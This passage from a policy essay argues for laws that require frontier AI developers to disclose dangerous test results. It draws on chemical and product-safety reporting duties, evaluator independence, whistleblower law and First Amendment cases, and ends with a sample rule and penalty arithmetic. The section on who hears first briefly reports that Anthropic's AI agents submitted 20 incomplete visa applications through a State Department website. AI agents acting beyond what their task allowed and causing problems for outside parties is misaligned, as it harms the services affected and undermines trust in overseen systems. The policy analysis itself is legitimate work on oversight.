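Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They admit that complex tests are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon score too high for the tests to show differences between them. They also expect companies to object that disclosing facts about usage would reveal how they operate and attract regulators' attention, and they again propose tiered disclosure in response.

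For a hospital, only the first category contains a warning. The other three help a legislator or an auditor judge whether the company would notice a danger and control it. A rule meant mainly to warn people could therefore require much less than the full list.

ARI focuses on the use of AI to build AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that the group had proposed a framework to give Washington a closer look at this. ARI's August blueprint had described how such disclosure could work. Developers would report quantities that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research, and would add their own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, only as a supplement. This is the right priority, given how little METR could learn from Anthropic's staff polls.

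Developers would also report how many of the AI's outputs a person examined, and whether supervisors could properly assess the amount of work they received. Most of this would stay confidential. ARI would require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, and have the government publish an annual report that combines the companies' figures. The public would then learn how fast the industry was automating its research, but not which company was furthest ahead.

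In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covered AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power, so companies can't easily claim that these things are impossible to measure. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports Anthropic's statements that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work and that 6% to 12% of computing power, depending on the type of research, goes to safety monitoring. But a rule could set common definitions, since a company that chooses its own can make itself look better, and readers can't compare two companies that define "oversight" differently.

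A weaker option is to let the government ask companies for information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which two members of the House introduced in August, would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI does AI research. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that the centre could request companies' internal figures, but that its evaluations would remain voluntary. A company with alarming figures could therefore decline to take part.

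Forecasts such as OpenAI's June 2025 statement about biology give people the most time to prepare, but they are the hardest disclosure to require because a company can comply with a vague one. A law can more easily require past evaluation scores, which outsiders can use to make their own forecasts.

### Reporting duties for chemicals and consumer goods

Makers of chemicals and consumer goods in the United States have had a duty to report newly found dangers since the 1970s. Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (1976), a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. In most cases, the EPA takes "immediately" to mean within 30 days. The civil penalty can reach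 nearly $50,000 a day for each violation, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges against people who knowingly break the law.

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act (1972) is stricter about time. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If it isn't sure the information is serious enough to report, it normally gets up to ten working days to investigate. The maximum civil penalty is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series. A company can report without admitting that its product is defective.

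DuPont's use of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, shows how the duty can fail. According to the EPA, DuPont found the chemical in the blood of pregnant workers at its West Virginia plant in 1981 and learned that it had passed from at least one of them to her fetus. By 1991 the company also knew that PFOA had reached the public water supply at a level above its own guideline. The EPA alleged that DuPont did not report either finding when it should have. The agency received key documents in 2001 from Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained them by suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer.

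In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained through its own administrative process. At the law's original maximum of $25,000 a day, a single 20-year violation would in theory have cost about $180 million. In *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare*, Nathaniel Rich (2016) put the settlement at less than 2% of what DuPont earned from PFOA that year.

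An AI law could copy several features of these duties. The chemical law applies once a company has evidence of a risk, even if nobody has been injured. It also covers chemicals that a company makes only for research, which are the nearest equivalent to an unreleased model. The deadline runs from the day the company gets the information. Under the consumer law, an honest report doesn't count as an admission of fault. That protection would probably make AI companies more willing to report, since Bonta used OpenAI's own report against the company. DuPont's settlement shows why a penalty has to grow with the company's profits and with how long it withheld the information.

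Other features apply less well to AI models. Toxicologists have standard tests for birth defects, but nobody has an equally settled test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. A model can also become more capable when a tester gives it better tools, whereas a chemical doesn't become more poisonous. A 30-day delay matters little for a chemical that harms people over decades, but it matters more for AI because an open model may catch up with a closed one in four months. Finally, a careless report about a model could help an attacker, while a report that a solvent damages the liver gives a poisoner little help.

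### Who hears first, and who can delay

The last difference is the main reason to tell a regulator before the public. Officials can check the result, warn the maintainers of affected software, and remove dangerous details from the public version. The current US government seems to prefer this approach. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads President Trump's AI task force, is considering mandatory reporting, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Another official will work on ways for developers to alert the government early to "violations, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Le groupe de travail américain sur l'IA trace la voie*. These plans mainly concern problems that have already occurred,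 so they might not cover a model that has dangerous capabilities but hasn't caused any problems.

The case for telling the public at once is that officials can withhold a report. *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (Sharon Lerner, 2021) found that the EPA had published only one of at least 1,240 such reports it had received since January 2019. The agency blamed a lack of resources and resumed publication the next year. By law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally can't publish a company's report unless it has sued, accepted a remedy such as a recall, obtained the company's consent or found that public safety requires publication.

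Leaving the timing to the company isn't a good alternative. In September OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the past six months and introduced a voluntary framework for reporting more, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. This was better than not disclosing them, but only OpenAI knew how long it had taken to report each one.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the filings in which companies disclose cybersecurity incidents. The SEC's rule for those filings contains a useful compromise on delays. It lets a company delay disclosure if the US attorney general decides that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to 30 more and then, in extraordinary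 cases of national security, by up to another 60. Beyond that, the company needs an order from the SEC. The company therefore can't decide to delay on its own, and an official who wants to suppress bad news has to keep renewing the delay. An attorney general who serves a president hostile to AI warnings could still abuse the power, but only for a few months.

The choice of enforcer also matters. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC can investigate false claims, but it would need scientists' help to recognise an implausible result.

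### Checking what companies report

Evaluators need to judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, as well as whether the evidence is genuine. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. A reviewer who had only confirmed that Anthropic reported the survey correctly would have missed these problems.

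They also need independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that the group takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that developers have given it free access to their models. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could make the next study harder by withdrawing that access. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let the four companies approve which non-public evidence it could disclose, but gave them no editorial control.

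Evaluators have a conflict of interest when the developers they evaluate pay them. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that, under a draft bill from Anthropic, developers might pay the salaries of the evaluators who judge whether a model is too dangerous. The evaluators would work under the Department of Commerce, which would reduce that conflict but not remove it.

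ARI tries to deal with this by having developers pay fees into a fund that the regulator controls. ARI would also cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one developer, and make evaluators rotate. Government examiners would do all the work at first. If there were eventually enough qualified private evaluators, two would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review. Using two evaluators would be expensive, but a developer that picked a friendly one would risk being exposed by the other.

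A coalition of advocacy groups wants Congress to require such checks. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and the other signatories argued that voluntary access reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also cited accounts from whistleblowers, who can sometimes point an evaluator to evidence that the company has not offered.

### Employees who speak when the company doesn't

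Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more protection in June 2024, in the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Weeks earlier, Vox had reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

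"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asks AI companies to stop banning employees from criticizing them over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. Its boldest request is that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, though it accepts that employees should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily. A company could reply that one employee may misjudge a danger or publish details that help an attacker. That risk is a good reason to make employees try the regulator first, provided the regulator must respond.

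California's SB 53 grants part of what they asked for. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. This section of the law doesn't list journalists among the people these employees can tell.

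Suppose a biologist at a developer finds that an unreleased model can help novices make a pathogen, and her managers do nothing. She can go to the attorney general under SB 53, but the company may argue that a locked-down model poses no specific danger. An engineer outside the safety team who sees the same result may have to rely on older laws that protect people who report illegal conduct. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would therefore make it illegal for a company to lie about following its own framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would protect the person who reports the lie.

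The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is more generous in that it can also protect people who go public if the authorities failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections could win enough votes in the newly elected US Congress to override a veto, though he is less sure of this than of some other measures.

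The resignations of 2026 show the limits of warning the public by resigning. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a public resignation letter that the world was in peril. Coxon's post in September, with its accusation that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had a larger effect. Ghaffary reports that anxiety about AI grew after it, and Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace within days. But neither Sharma nor Coxon told hospitals which capability to prepare for. Someone who resigns also can no longer observe the company's next model, so the public gets one warning from that person and no further news.

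Staff can also speak out together without leaving their companies. In July, according to MeriTalk, more than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement calling for government support for international work on managing automated AI development. A company can't easily punish so many people, but a text that so many can sign is bound to be more general than a protected report to a regulator, which can contain the test result.

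### What the Constitution lets a law require

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people or companies to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add this. Courts treat such requirements leniently if they cover "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers, serve a legitimate purpose and aren't too burdensome.

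The Court limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to display a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the lenient test didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. It found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, but said it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

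Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are closer to AI. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a state law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this probably forced them to reveal opinions on disputed political questions, so it applied the strictest test and ruled against the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children. The court held that these reports could be compelled speech even though they were confidential.

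Courts can also strike down a required warning when scientists disagree about the risk. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same appeals court rejected a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but most regulators disagreed. A state that made developers declare that AI "may cause human extinction" would face the same difficulty.

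A requirement to publish a factual result is much safer. A company that publishes "This model solved 34 of 100 tasks on the following test" is describing its own product and taking no side in a dispute. A requirement to disclose that a score is above a legal threshold is also fairly safe, as long as the law defines the threshold by the score and not by a judgement about danger. A requirement to estimate the chance of a catastrophe is riskier, because honest experts could give very different estimates.

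The lenient test grew out of advertising, and a company isn't advertising a model that it offers to nobody. A court might therefore apply a stricter test to disclosures about unreleased models, which are the ones the public most needs. But these cases all concerned other subjects, and a judge may well see the ability to help make a weapon as an ordinary matter of public safety.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by having the developer report facts and a government agency say, in its own name, how worried people should be. The First Amendment doesn't limit an agency's own warnings in this way, and the government already warns the public about tornadoes.

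### A sample rule

A rule built from the better options might read as follows.

1. This rule applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.
2. The company must test every such model for a published list of dangers, by methods the regulator approves, within 30 days of first using it internally.
3. If a result reaches a listed score, or leaves it unclear whether the model would reach it, the company must send the full results to the regulator within four business days.
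4. Within 30 days of the result, the company must publish the type of danger, the score, the score of its best public model and the limits of the test. It must leave out how it built the model and anything that would help someone carry out an attack. The regulator must add its own estimate of the danger and advice for the people exposed.
5. Only the attorney general can delay publication, for 30 days at a time and 120 days in total.
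6. Every quarter, the company must publish the latest scores of its most capable model, released or not, or confirm that nothing has changed.
7. An evaluator chosen and paid by the regulator may read the test records and interview staff. Any employee may report to the regulator, and may go public if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days.
8. A company that breaks this rule must pay 0.02% of its annual revenue, or $100,000 if that is more, for each day of the violation. A truthful report is not an admission of fault.

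The first clause uses ARI's spending limit instead of revenue, so it covers a well-funded start-up that has no product to sell. The second prevents a company from avoiding the rule by not testing. It also follows a principle from Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that policy should not disadvantage more cautious companies, which would test anyway.

The first case is a false alarm. In a small trial, novices who use a new model do better at a laboratory task than novices without it, but the result is inconclusive. The company reports it, and the regulator publishes an estimated 30% chance that the model gives novices serious help. A larger trial then finds no effect. A hospital that checked its emergency supplies in response has lost very little. The regulator wasn't wrong to say 30%, since most dangers with that estimate should turn out not to be real.

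Over many such notices, the public can score the regulator. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the danger proves real and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If three in ten dangers prove real, a regulator that says 30% every time scores 0.21, while one that says 90% every time scores 0.57. The rule still encourages too many reports, because it punishes silence and not excessive caution. The regulator's estimates would have to tell people which notices matter.

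Next, suppose that a company with revenue of $50 billion finds a dangerous capability and hides it for 90 days to protect $300 million in sales. To do so, it also has to publish a false quarterly statement. Suppose that the evaluator has a 40% chance of discovering the result and an employee a 30% chance of reporting it. If these are independent, the chance that the regulator finds out is

1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58%

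The penalty is $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days, so the expected penalty for hiding the result is about $520 million, which is more than the company would gain by hiding it. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, as in California, hiding the result would be very profitable. The rule works less well if only five people know the result and all of them own shares, since the chance that an employee reports it could then be close to zero. At a 40% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $360 million, only slightly more than the company would gain.

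The hardest test of a disclosure rule is whether it still helps defenders if it makes rivals work faster. Suppose, as before, that the company would release the model two months after the discovery and that an open model would match it four months after release. A public notice one month after the discovery gives defenders five months to prepare instead of four. If the notice leads rivals to produce the open model r months earlier, defenders gain only if r is less than one. If the company instead waits six months to release the model, and the open model still follows four months later, the notice gives defenders nine months instead of four, and they gain as long as r is less than five. The rule is therefore most valuable for models that stay internal for a long time, and of doubtful value for those about to be released.

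Publishing quarterly scores is also risky because developers that discover they are almost level have the strongest reason to cut corners. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions on similar grounds, saying that publishing what drives the company's speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The regulator could publish broad bands instead of exact scores, but outsiders would then find it harder to measure the trend. Bands make sense for research automation, where exact figures may help rivals more than anyone else. For hacking and biology, defenders' need for exact scores justifies the risk.
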